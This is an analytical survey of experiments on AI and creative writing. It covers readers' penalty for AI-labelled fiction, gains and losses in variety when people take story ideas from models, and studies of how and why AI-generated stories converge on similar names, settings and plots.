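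The researchers spent much of their effort trying to remove the penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), their report on the first experiment, found it mainly for poems in the first person, perhaps because readers objected to a machine saying "I". Later experiments with prose did not reliably replicate this. Replacing human characters with aliens reduced the penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait increased the penalty the first time and had no effect in two further attempts.

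In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's writing with five human stories that had won a magazine's annual competition between 2018 and 2022. Participants who believed that an AI had written a story still rated it 0.39 points lower, so the penalty cannot have come from weaknesses in AI prose. The penalty was the same size when participants were told that a person had written the story with the help of an AI model.

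People who get their ideas from a model and say so may therefore be marked down as much as if the model had written the whole piece. But the label in that experiment was vague, and readers may have imagined that the person only pressed a button. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) used essays and stories that people had actually written with different kinds of AI assistance, and found that disclosure lowered ratings most when the AI had generated the content. A label saying that AI had suggested only the premise might lower them less.

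In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for stories credited to AI. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, credited to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. On a scale of 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 under the human name and 4.52 under Claude's. That gap of about 4% is not far from the average that Raj and colleagues found, but with about 80 people under each label, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a penalty of that size. Surprisingly, the stories scored lowest, at 4.37, when no author was named. If that isn't due to chance, readers may prefer stories with a named author, whether human or AI.

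When the story was credited to J. Taylor, readers typically estimated that it had taken 148 minutes to write. When it was credited to Claude, the typical estimate was six minutes, which was still longer than Claude took. People who thought more time had gone into a story also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, but those who liked AI were not.

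### What readers will give up for the ending

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers would back up their ratings with money and time, since a reader gives up nothing by marking down a story on a questionnaire. They asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American short-story writer, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. In December 2024, 654 Americans read a short biography of Brown and then the first part of the story. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half were told ChatGPT had.

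The story stopped just as the professor began to answer an email from a student who had used AI for her assignment. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text to get it. The researchers drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending and paid only the price drawn, so participants had no reason to offer more or less than the ending was worth to them.

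The story scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of quality when it carried ChatGPT's name. Yet the two groups of readers offered almost the same amount of money, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and almost the same amount of work, and they spent about the same time reading. The 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but their offers were no lower.

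Abel and Johnson conclude that professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay. That may be right, but the AI label could also have reduced offers by as much as the fall in ratings predicts without the experiment detecting it. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out only reductions of more than roughly 2.5 cents.

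The irony of an AI writing about a professor tempted by machines might also have made some readers want the ending more, though almost nobody gave curiosity about AI as a reason to pay. Everyone had already read half the story, and people often finish stories they don't admire to find out what happens, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to start one. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues asked people to give up ten cents to read another text, and the AI label made no significant difference there either. But in that experiment, a plain AI label had not significantly lowered the story's appeal in the first place.

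A rough calculation shows how a label might affect the blind results. Suppose that ratings of two texts follow bell curves with the same spread, and that one text is d standard deviations better on average. A random reader of the better text will then rate it above a random reader's rating of the other with probability

p = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The 57% of choices that lay readers gave to prompted AI corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Abel and Johnson's penalty of 0.28 would wipe it out. The 70% for fine-tuned AI corresponds to a lead of 0.74, which the penalty would reduce to 0.46, leaving the AI text with about 63% of choices. This combines different texts and different measures, so the figures are only a guide, but they suggest that honest labels would cancel a small advantage in quality and merely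 dent a large one. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave the question open, and note that readers might choose a cheaper AI book even if they knew where it came from.

### Prejudice or preference

Readers who rate a story lower because it is labelled as AI-written are prejudiced if the label makes them misjudge the text. But they may judge the text correctly and also care who wrote it, which is a preference and isn't irrational. In the same way, people pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy without believing that the copy has worse colours.

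Some of the evidence looks like prejudice. Abel and Johnson's participants found the story more predictable when they thought that ChatGPT had written it, although every word was the same. They also found it less atmospheric. A story does not become easier to guess because a machine wrote it. (The label did change what people guessed, since those who thought that ChatGPT was the author were more likely to expect the professor to start using AI and to be pleased with the result.)

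Authenticity is different, because it can depend on who the author is. A first-person story about grief may seem authentic partly because readers assume its author has lost someone, so learning that a machine wrote it is relevant to their judgment. The effect on authenticity was among the largest in Abel and Johnson's experiment. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty vanished once they accounted statistically for how authentic people found the text. This suggests that perceived authenticity helps explain the penalty, but calling a text inauthentic may be little more than another way of saying that a machine wrote it.

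The estimates of writing time could support either view. Readers might treat effort as a clue to quality, which would be a mistake when they can judge the text itself. Or they might value the effort for its own sake, in which case the AI label gives them accurate information. Chiang's example of a child's fan letter illustrates this second possibility, since the athlete who receives it doesn't care whether a machine could have written a better one.

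People who really prefer human authors should be willing to pay more for their work, but Abel and Johnson's method wasn't suited to testing this. Among the participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% cited the livelihood of human writers. But the money came out of a bonus from the researchers, and none of it went to Jason Brown, so even someone who cared a great deal about novelists' incomes had no reason to offer more for the ending. A better experiment would sell complete stories and tell buyers who gets the money, so that purchases would reveal their preferences. It would also ask questions about the text that have correct answers, such as how the story ends, because wrong answers would reveal prejudice.

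On present evidence, the penalty for fiction labeled as AI-written probably reflects both prejudice against AI and a wish to hear from another person. The distinction matters for anyone deciding whether to use AI, because prejudice might fade as readers read more AI writing they enjoy, while the wish to hear from a person would remain even if AI wrote perfectly.

### What audiences say they want

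When people answer questions about AI without a text to judge, they clearly favor human authors. Abel and Johnson asked participants what they would have paid if the other kind of author, human or AI, had written the story. About 62% would have paid the same, 36.6% would have paid more for a human author, and only 1.5% would have paid more for AI. In the blind tests, lay readers chose the AI text more often than the human one. The same person may prefer an AI text without knowing its author and still prefer not to buy books written by AI.

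*Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026), which draws on research by the firm NRG, reports that opposition is also strong among young cinemagoers, even though they use AI themselves. It describes a 22-year-old who was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August when an animated segment began to look wrong to him. He concluded that it was generative AI and found it "really off-putting". Roth later admitted using AI in some scenes and was heavily criticized on social media.

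Without being prompted by a label, the viewer disliked the images and then worked out that AI was the cause, much as the MFA-trained experts may have done with ChatGPT's clichés. He complained that the images seemed to be trying to emulate something. Better technology could fix that, as fine-tuning resolved the experts' complaints. The later anger at Roth was about the use of AI itself, so better images would not have prevented it.

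Unlike the animation or the prose, a film concept shows viewers no sign of where it came from, so they can object to an AI concept only if somebody tells them about it. When Crosby and McKenzie told people, it made little difference, perhaps because the pitches also named a director and a cast. People who say in surveys that they oppose AI in films may be thinking of synthetic actors or strange-looking animation, and may have no opinion about who thought of the plot.

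## Experiments in which people get ideas from AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, tested how much a plot idea from a model helps people write a story. They asked 293 adults in Britain, who were not selected for writing ability, to write a story of exactly eight sentences for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer one of three settings: the open seas, a jungle or another planet.

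About a third of the writers worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary of an adventure in the writer's setting. Writers could read the ideas but not copy and paste them. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who could ask for an idea did so, and those allowed five asked for 2.55 on average.

Another 600 people rated the stories from 1 to 9 without knowing which writers had received help. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. "Usefulness" covered how well the story suited its readers, whether it could grow into a book and whether a publisher might want it. All the writers had first taken the Divergent Association Task, a word test of creativity, so Doshi and Hauser could compare high scorers with low ones.

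| Gain over writers without AI ideas | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Novelty, low scorers | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Usefulness, low scorers | 5.5% | 11.5% |

The gains are reliable but small. Stories written without AI averaged about 3.8 for novelty. Access to five AI ideas added 0.31 points, leaving the average still below the middle of the scale. Readers found the assisted stories more enjoyable and noticed more plot twists, but didn't find them any funnier.

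Among the lowest scorers, access to five ideas also raised ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6% and how enjoyable they were by up to 22.6%. These figures are estimates for the bottom of the range, taken from a trend fitted across all the test scores. Such a large improvement in the prose is surprising, because GPT-4 had supplied only a summary. Having a plot may have left people more time to work on their sentences, or they may have retyped some of GPT-4's phrases, which the ban on pasting did not prevent.

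### Levelling up is not matching the best

When writers had five ideas available, readers rated low scorers' stories about as highly as high scorers' stories. High scorers gained almost nothing, though they asked for ideas as often as everyone else. Doshi and Hauser did not test why. The simplest explanation is that a strong writer's own idea was already about as good as GPT-4's, while a weak writer replaced a poor idea with a decent one. Strong writers also could not steer the model the way Schrader could by asking for a Paul Schrader film, because every request used the same plain wording.

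The high scorers in this experiment were people from an online recruitment site who did well at listing ten unrelated words. A weak writer who catches up with them has made a real gain, but is still far from writing as well as Patricio Pron. Doshi and Hauser also found no evidence that GPT-4's ideas made the best stories better than what especially creative people could write alone.

Two sets of stories can also have the same average quality but differ in how good the best ones are. Suppose two writers' stories both have an average quality of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for one writer and 0.7 for the other. The more erratic writer will produce a story that scores above 2 about once in 44 attempts, and the steadier one about once in 470. A publisher looking for one story to print would notice this difference, though a teacher marking the whole class might not.

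The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Stories about the same jungle all score high on this scale, and the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The assisted stories were also closer to GPT-4's own ideas.

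Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma because each writer had good reason to keep asking AI for ideas, and none could have seen the resulting loss of variety. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they and their co-authors report that individual work also improved and variety also fell in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

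### Keeping the plan or keeping the prose

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI supplied the ideas and people did the writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may work better for people to supply the ideas and AI to do the writing. In its experiment, one contributor planned a story, a second wrote it, and it then went through two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor was either a person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, and saw only the prompt and what the previous contributor had passed on. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7.

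Li and colleagues measured diversity as the average embedding distance between a story and the others written from the same prompt under the same arrangement.

| Who did the work | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.35 | 0.53 |
| AI only | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| Person plans, AI does the rest | About the AI level | 0.36 |
| Person writes the draft, AI does the rest | About the AI level | 0.28 |
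| Person reviews, AI does the rest | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| Person revises, AI does the rest | 4.54 | 0.40 |

The AI-only stories scored higher than the human ones but closely resembled one another. Two that started from the same prompt were both about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. People working from that prompt strayed much further from it. One of them ignored the plan and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person kept the scene but made it what an AI experienced when it first became conscious. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

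That reviser changed the scene's meaning, which GPT-4 Turbo rarely did. Li and colleagues had another language model label the changes in each story. According to those labels, people often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded the existing text or added detail.

When a person supplied only the plan, the stories were rated roughly as creative as the AI-only ones and were almost twice as varied. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions removed some of that variety, but only about half as much as when a person had written the draft from an AI plan. A human reviser added the most variety, because no AI worked on the text afterwards, but the average creativity rating fell to 4.54. That fall could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons and only about two dozen stories in each arrangement. People who only commented on the AI's drafts had almost no effect on variety,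 and they enjoyed the work less than the people who wrote.

The planners were ordinary people who earned $3.25 for about twenty minutes' work. The ratings give less support than they seem to for advising someone who feels short of ideas to keep the planning and let AI write the prose. Drafts that people wrote were rated near the human level of creativity at first and closer to the AI level after GPT-4 Turbo revised them, which suggests that raters were responding largely to how polished the writing was. If so, the good scores for human-planned stories show that an amateur's plan did no harm that lay readers noticed, but they are little evidence that the plan was good.

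Neither the writers nor the raters were experts, and Li and colleagues limit their claims to everyday writing. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model by 2026 standards. They ran it at a low temperature, although a rerun at a higher one still gave less variety than people did. The diversity measure has its own weakness, since it rewards a story for straying from the prompt. (They also threw out several stories about a dragon and a world without pain. The same tale had turned up in different chains, and they suspected that people had taken it from somewhere.)

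### Paying people to be original

Participants in these experiments had little reason to resist the AI's suggestions, because they earned the same whether or not their stories stood out. Jo and Raghavan (2026) changed these incentives in two randomised trials with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use the AI as much as they liked. Some participants competed for bonuses given only for the most original work, while others could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

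Most people with the AI asked it for a complete draft, regardless of the bonus, and the drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. People then rewrote the drafts, and the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final submissions. But on most measures, the submissions were still more alike than the work of people who had no AI. This happened in the story trial even though everyone had spent up to five minutes planning before the AI appeared. A human plan preserves some variety, as it did in the study by Li and colleagues, but not all of it.

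A bonus for originality made the AI-assisted camera pitches reliably more varied on six of seven embedding-based measures. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The bonus did not make AI users' work as varied as that of people writing alone in either trial.

The people competing on originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In a typical camera pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI when people competed on originality, compared with 87% when they competed on quality. In the story trial, people competing on originality spent up to 50% longer writing their prompts, but this added little variety. Most of the variety seems to have come from their own editing, though Jo and Raghavan did not randomly assign people to keep more or less of the text, so they cannot be sure that editing was the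 cause.

Technical quality fell slightly when people aimed for originality. A language model scored this using the rubric for organisation and technique, so the trials don't show whether readers would have preferred the more varied stories. Experience with AI did not help people write more distinctive stories. The participants who kept the most AI text reported more experience of writing with AI than those who kept the least, and their prompts were no more sophisticated. Practice with a chatbot may teach people to trust it, or people who like its prose may use it more.

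### When the AI is taken away

Someone who relies on a model for ideas might gradually lose the ability to come up with them. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs of this in 1,100 people, using GPT-4o. In their first experiment, 460 people had two minutes to think of unusual uses for each of several objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. For three objects, some people saw seven ideas from the AI, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did the task for a new object without help.

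The people who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well alone as those who had never had help. Those who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas, and each person's ideas were more like one another. A second experiment, with 640 people, used puzzles in which one word connects three others, as book connects shelf, log and worm. Afterwards, people who had received the answers were not reliably worse at solving puzzles alone than people who had worked alone throughout. The share of puzzles solved was 10.6 percentage points lower among people the AI had coached with hints than among those who had always worked alone.

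Coaching did more harm than giving the answer away, which is odd because teachers usually assume the opposite. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the longer advice may have tired people or interrupted the moment of insight. They warn in their abstract that AI help may hinder independent creativity, but only coaching did clear harm, and that harm appeared within minutes. The puzzles also have a single right answer, so they don't measure taste.

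*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the longest of these experiments on creative tasks. Every day for a week, 61 students listed unusual uses for an object and invented features for a product, with a follow-up a month later. About half used ChatGPT, running GPT-4, from the second day to the sixth, and everyone worked without it on the first and last days. The ChatGPT users scored far higher while they had it. Some of that lead may come from producing more ideas, because the researchers added up the novelty scores of each person's ideas.

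On the seventh day, when the students no longer had ChatGPT, their lead mostly disappeared. The paper concludes that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", which is too strong. These students scored no worse than the others, and slightly better on most measures, so five days of using ChatGPT had not reduced their own ability. The similarity among their ideas lasted longer than their lead. A month later, when everyone thought of uses for a sponge without help, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the control group's (an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33).

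Evidence of harm is stronger outside creative work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their assisted scores overstated their ability.

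Neither result shows that skills decline over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind and finds that it does not yet establish lasting skill loss. In one study it reviews, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas (a type of growth) in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, but other things may have changed over the same period.

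For people with few ideas, never acquiring a skill may be a bigger worry than losing it. In the logic puzzles, people who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available improved more. Schrader's four to six months of testing and discarding an idea presumably also taught him to recognize a bad one. Someone who accepts a finished premise in a minute skips that practice, though no experiment has followed writers long enough to measure how this affects them.

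### Whether weak creators can spot a good suggestion

People can benefit from a model's ideas without having good taste. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request only one idea had nothing to choose between, yet the low scorers among them still wrote more novel stories. Readers rated stories by writers allowed up to five ideas 5.1% more useful than stories by writers allowed one. The writers allowed five may have picked the best idea, combined two, or kept asking until they got one they liked.

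Other evidence suggests that people are poor at recognising the value of a model's suggestions. In the experiment with everyday objects, GPT-4o's suggestions averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas submitted by people who could see them. These people could have copied all seven suggestions, but they submitted only about five ideas each, including their own. Some may not have seen that the AI's ideas were better, and others probably preferred to use their own. In the word puzzles, people readily accepted GPT-4o's answers because anyone can check that "book" goes with shelf, log and worm, whereas there is no such check for a film premise.

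The students in the week-long experiment also had to pick the most creative idea on their own list each day. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared each pick with the idea that the raters had scored highest. Access to more ideas did little to improve the ChatGPT users' judgement. Over the five days they used it, they chose better than the control group in only two of ten comparisons. Doshi and Hauser's writers also misjudged their own stories, and those who had the lowest opinion of their work were no more likely to have asked the AI for ideas.

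In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), beginners making music with AI generated large numbers of options and found sorting them slow and frustrating. One student recalled that at first "every idea was like a good idea". Another liked the fifth beat and ignored the rest, which is a reasonable way to stop but a poor way to find the best option. De Freitas and colleagues propose rewriting all ideas in one plain format before anyone judges them, so that nobody mistakes polish for quality. A person choosing among a chatbot's premises could similarly reduce each to one plain sentence, though this would not help if the premises were all equally polished and equally dull.

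Recognising a good suggestion may also matter less than being able to use it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Students who already had more expertise and creative ability produced better revisions, but those who judged the proposals most accurately did not. The experiment tested revising rather than choosing, and GPT-3.5 was a weak source of ideas, but the result fits Pron's success with GPT-4's dull titles.

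People with few ideas can therefore use a model to supply the premises, fill out the plot and write most of the sentences. Ordinary readers will probably like the result more than what those people would have written alone. The people using the model still have to decide which premise is worth a year's work and which of its scenes to cut. They also have to suspect that others using the same chatbot have come up with their favorite premise, which is hard to tell from a single conversation.

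People who steer an AI themselves seem to get more very good ideas but also more poor ones. In a small test of a design tool, *Scanvas* (2026) compared ideas that users had steered with ideas the AI had generated on its own. The users' ideas were more varied and received a larger share of top ratings, but they included a few poor ones, while the automated ideas included none. The automated ideas received only 40 ratings, so the difference in top ratings is weak evidence. Skill seems to affect how much people gain from steering, since Youngblood and colleagues also report that professional artists get more out of the same AI systems than laypeople do.

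## Measurements of how alike AI ideas are

Researchers can find out how many users of a chatbot would get the same premise by making the same request thousands of times. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OLMo, a small model with public training data. They used only five variations of the request "Write a story".

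Lighthouses appear in 51% of the stories and keepers in 48%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Of all the stories, 88% contain at least one of 11 words, which include those three names, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has spent forty years tending a lighthouse that signals to the stars, and its lamp is a captured nebula. Someone who read only that story might well think it original.

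These requests gave the models no details to build on. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts and in larger models, but their counts cover only simple prompts and small models. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that AI characters also follow patterns. They are more likely than human-written characters to be stylised and to change during the story, for example from sad to joyful.

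Banning a model's most common character names mostly leads it to overuse other names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this on 20 models, most of them small. With each model's 20 most common names banned, Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times, and a Qwen model switched from Elara to Zog. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help, but a program that counted names across all the stories and skipped any that were becoming too common cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Ordinary users can't count the names in everyone else's stories, though, and changing a character's name doesn't change other repeated elements, such as a lighthouse setting.

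### Turning similarity into a number

Counting words cannot show that two stories share a plot if they have no unusual words in common. Most studies therefore use embeddings and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance d defined earlier.

Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate the idea with three products from their study: an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose these had only two each, with the book holder at (5, 1), the riser at (5, 0) and the strap at (0, 5). The similarity between the book holder and the riser is 25 / (5.1 × 5) = 0.98. The strap's similarity is 0.20 to the book holder and 0 to the riser. The average over the three pairs is 0.39. If a tablet stand at (4, 0) replaces the strap, the average rises to 0.99. In the real data, the average similarity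 was 0.22 for the MBA students' ideas and 0.41 for GPT-4's.

A similarity score means little without a fair comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, they found that 20% to 32% also passed 0.8, so much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question.

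The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People might also make this comparison, though neither study gave them the prompt.

Embeddings also have trouble telling a new idea from new wording. *GENIE* (2026) edited 100 AI stories in two ways, either changing a single feature, such as the plot or the setting, or only paraphrasing the text. Changing the plot left the average cosine distance at 0.34. In standardised terms, paraphrasing moved it about twice as far as a new plot did (0.45 against 0.22). Both shifts were small, but a measure of new ideas should respond more to a new plot than to a paraphrase. A measure based on how well a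 set of texts compresses did much worse, barely responding to new plots but responding strongly to paraphrases.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether wording explained the gap between people and GPT-4 by having an AI rephrase all 400 of their product ideas. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so wording explains little of it. For longer stories, *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses a language model to reduce each story to a diagram of its characters, places and events. Labels such as "Character1" replace names, so Elias and Hemlock count as the same character. The model then estimates how many changes would turn one diagram into another, relative to the size of the larger one.

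### Asking which of two stories is closer

People can also compare plots directly. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave people a reference story and asked which of two other stories had a more similar narrative. All three stories were responses to the same Reddit writing prompt. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time.

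When the reference was an AI story and the judges chose between a story from a different model and a human one, they chose the AI story 91% of the time. When the AI candidate came from the same model as the reference, they chose it every time, although there were only seven such sets.

Thennal D K and Hatzel made a larger comparison of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using software that breaks each story into themes, actions and outcomes. The software agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. The researchers calculated how often a story was closer to another story from the same source than to one from elsewhere. This would happen 50% of the time if the source made no difference. It happened between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the models, and 30.8% of the time for people.

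A figure below 50% means that a human story was usually closer to an AI story than to another human one. This counterintuitive result can arise when AI stories are more generic than human ones. Suppose that each human story lies at a distance of 1 from a generic version of the prompt, in a direction at right angles to all the others. Two human stories are then √2, or about 1.41, apart, while an AI story at the generic centre is only 1 away from each of them. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise interpret their result as models converging on a "mean" narrative.

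However, the two human stories for each prompt had different authors, while the same model wrote both of its stories. A novelist who answered one prompt twice might also repeat herself a good deal, so the comparison cannot show that Claude is more repetitive than a single writer. It is more relevant to what would happen if a thousand people asked Claude for premises instead of writing their own. It also shows that changing models is a poor substitute for changing authors. Even when the comparison included models from other companies, an AI story was closer to the human candidate only 9% to 17% of the time.

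### Where the sameness comes from

Language models learn to predict likely text, and a river is a likely comparison for time. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether models favour such comparisons before post-training. They took a version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text and used about a thousand examples to teach it to follow instructions. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none used the test topics or the comparisons that models usually make for them. For four of the five topics, the trained model still produced one comparison clearly more often than any other.

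Fortier and colleagues then added one example in which time is a sandwich and asked for metaphors about time. The model produced rivers in 48% of answers and did not copy the sandwich. Examples that used the model's most common metaphors had far more effect, raising those metaphors to between 48% and 92% of answers. The sandwich needed five to seven repetitions before the model used it. This is good evidence that some of the sameness starts in the first stage of training, at least for metaphors and in a small model.

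A tendency to write likely text cannot explain why models use the name Elias so often, though. Hamilton and Mimno found that the name occurs about 3 times per million words in contemporary novels and 4 times in the fiction from OLMo's first stage of training, but 53 times in the stories used for post-training and 2,428 times in the stories that the four models wrote. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share of stories that do rises from 3% in the first stage of post-training to 8% in the stage that trains on preferences and 11% in the last stage.

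The sandwich and Elias findings are compatible. A single odd example had little effect, but a few repetitions were enough, and the post-training stories contain many lighthouses. It is less clear why those stories had more influence than the other 96%. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They have not tested this.

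Human preferences may also make AI writing more alike. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred familiar text. If training rewards familiarity, it should act much like lowering the temperature. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of post-training. Before preference training, OLMo was the least repetitive of all the models they tested, and raising its temperature made its stories noticeably more varied. After preference training, raising the temperature had little effect.

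Fortier and colleagues tested a wider range of open-ended questions and found that most of the sameness was already present before preference training, which increased it only modestly. Preference training therefore probably makes stories more alike but is not the original cause of their sameness.

The number of people who use the same model also affects how alike the ideas are. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for long lists of product ideas, the ideas had a diversity of 0.68, where diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. When they asked for one idea in each of many separate sessions, diversity fell to 0.45. In a list, the model predicts each idea from text that includes the earlier ones, so it can move away from them. Each separate session starts without those earlier ideas, as it does when a hundred users each ask for one premise. Someone who wants an uncommon idea may do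 better to ask for a long list and skip the first ideas.

### How much variety people can recover

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-4o's ideas less alike. The last column shows what share of the gap between human ideas and GPT-4o's ideas from a plain prompt each method closed.

| Source of product ideas | Diversity | Share of GPT-4o's gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 | |
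| Pool of models from four companies | 0.763 | |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 | 83% |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 | 64% |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 | 60% |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 0.698 | 20% |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.679 | 0% |
| GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 | Gap grew |

The methods that made ideas more varied gave the model a different starting point each time, such as the persona of a nursing student who works night shifts. Stranger personas, such as Martians, produced ideas that were less like the human ones but still similar to each other. Asking for bolder ideas made them more alike because many added a scent. A screenwriter who keeps asking a chatbot to be more daring may likewise get ideas that resemble each other.

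Pooling models from different companies raised diversity to a level statistically indistinguishable from the students'. But the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.756 alone, and the pool improved on that by only 0.007. The practical advantage of pooling is that nobody has to know in advance which model is best.

Newer models generally produced more varied ideas than the GPT-4 of March 2023, which scored 0.585, but all of them scored below the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, was an exception to this improvement, scoring only 0.495 because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

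Since AI ideas cost almost nothing, another remedy is to generate many more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 AI ideas and 0.478 with 1,000. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous for a 12% reduction from ten times as many ideas. The hardest student idea to match was still 0.711 away. However, the average distance was still falling at 1,000 ideas.

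Stories have been harder to diversify than products. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but this had little success. *GENIE* tested four remedies, including asking for an outline first and blending in the raw text predictor's choices. None raised the novelty of any feature by more than 0.04 on its own scale, whereas deliberately rewriting a story's setting raised the setting's novelty by 0.14. Personas look more promising. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) found that personas made very short stories by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more varied.

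Developers can also change the model itself. In CreativeInstruct, a method from Sahu and colleagues, a raw text predictor and its post-trained version first write texts together. The raw version supplies words where the next word is uncertain, and the post-trained version writes the rest. Sahu and colleagues put tags around the raw version's contributions and train the post-trained version on 12,000 of these texts. It learns to insert the tags itself and to write less predictably after them.

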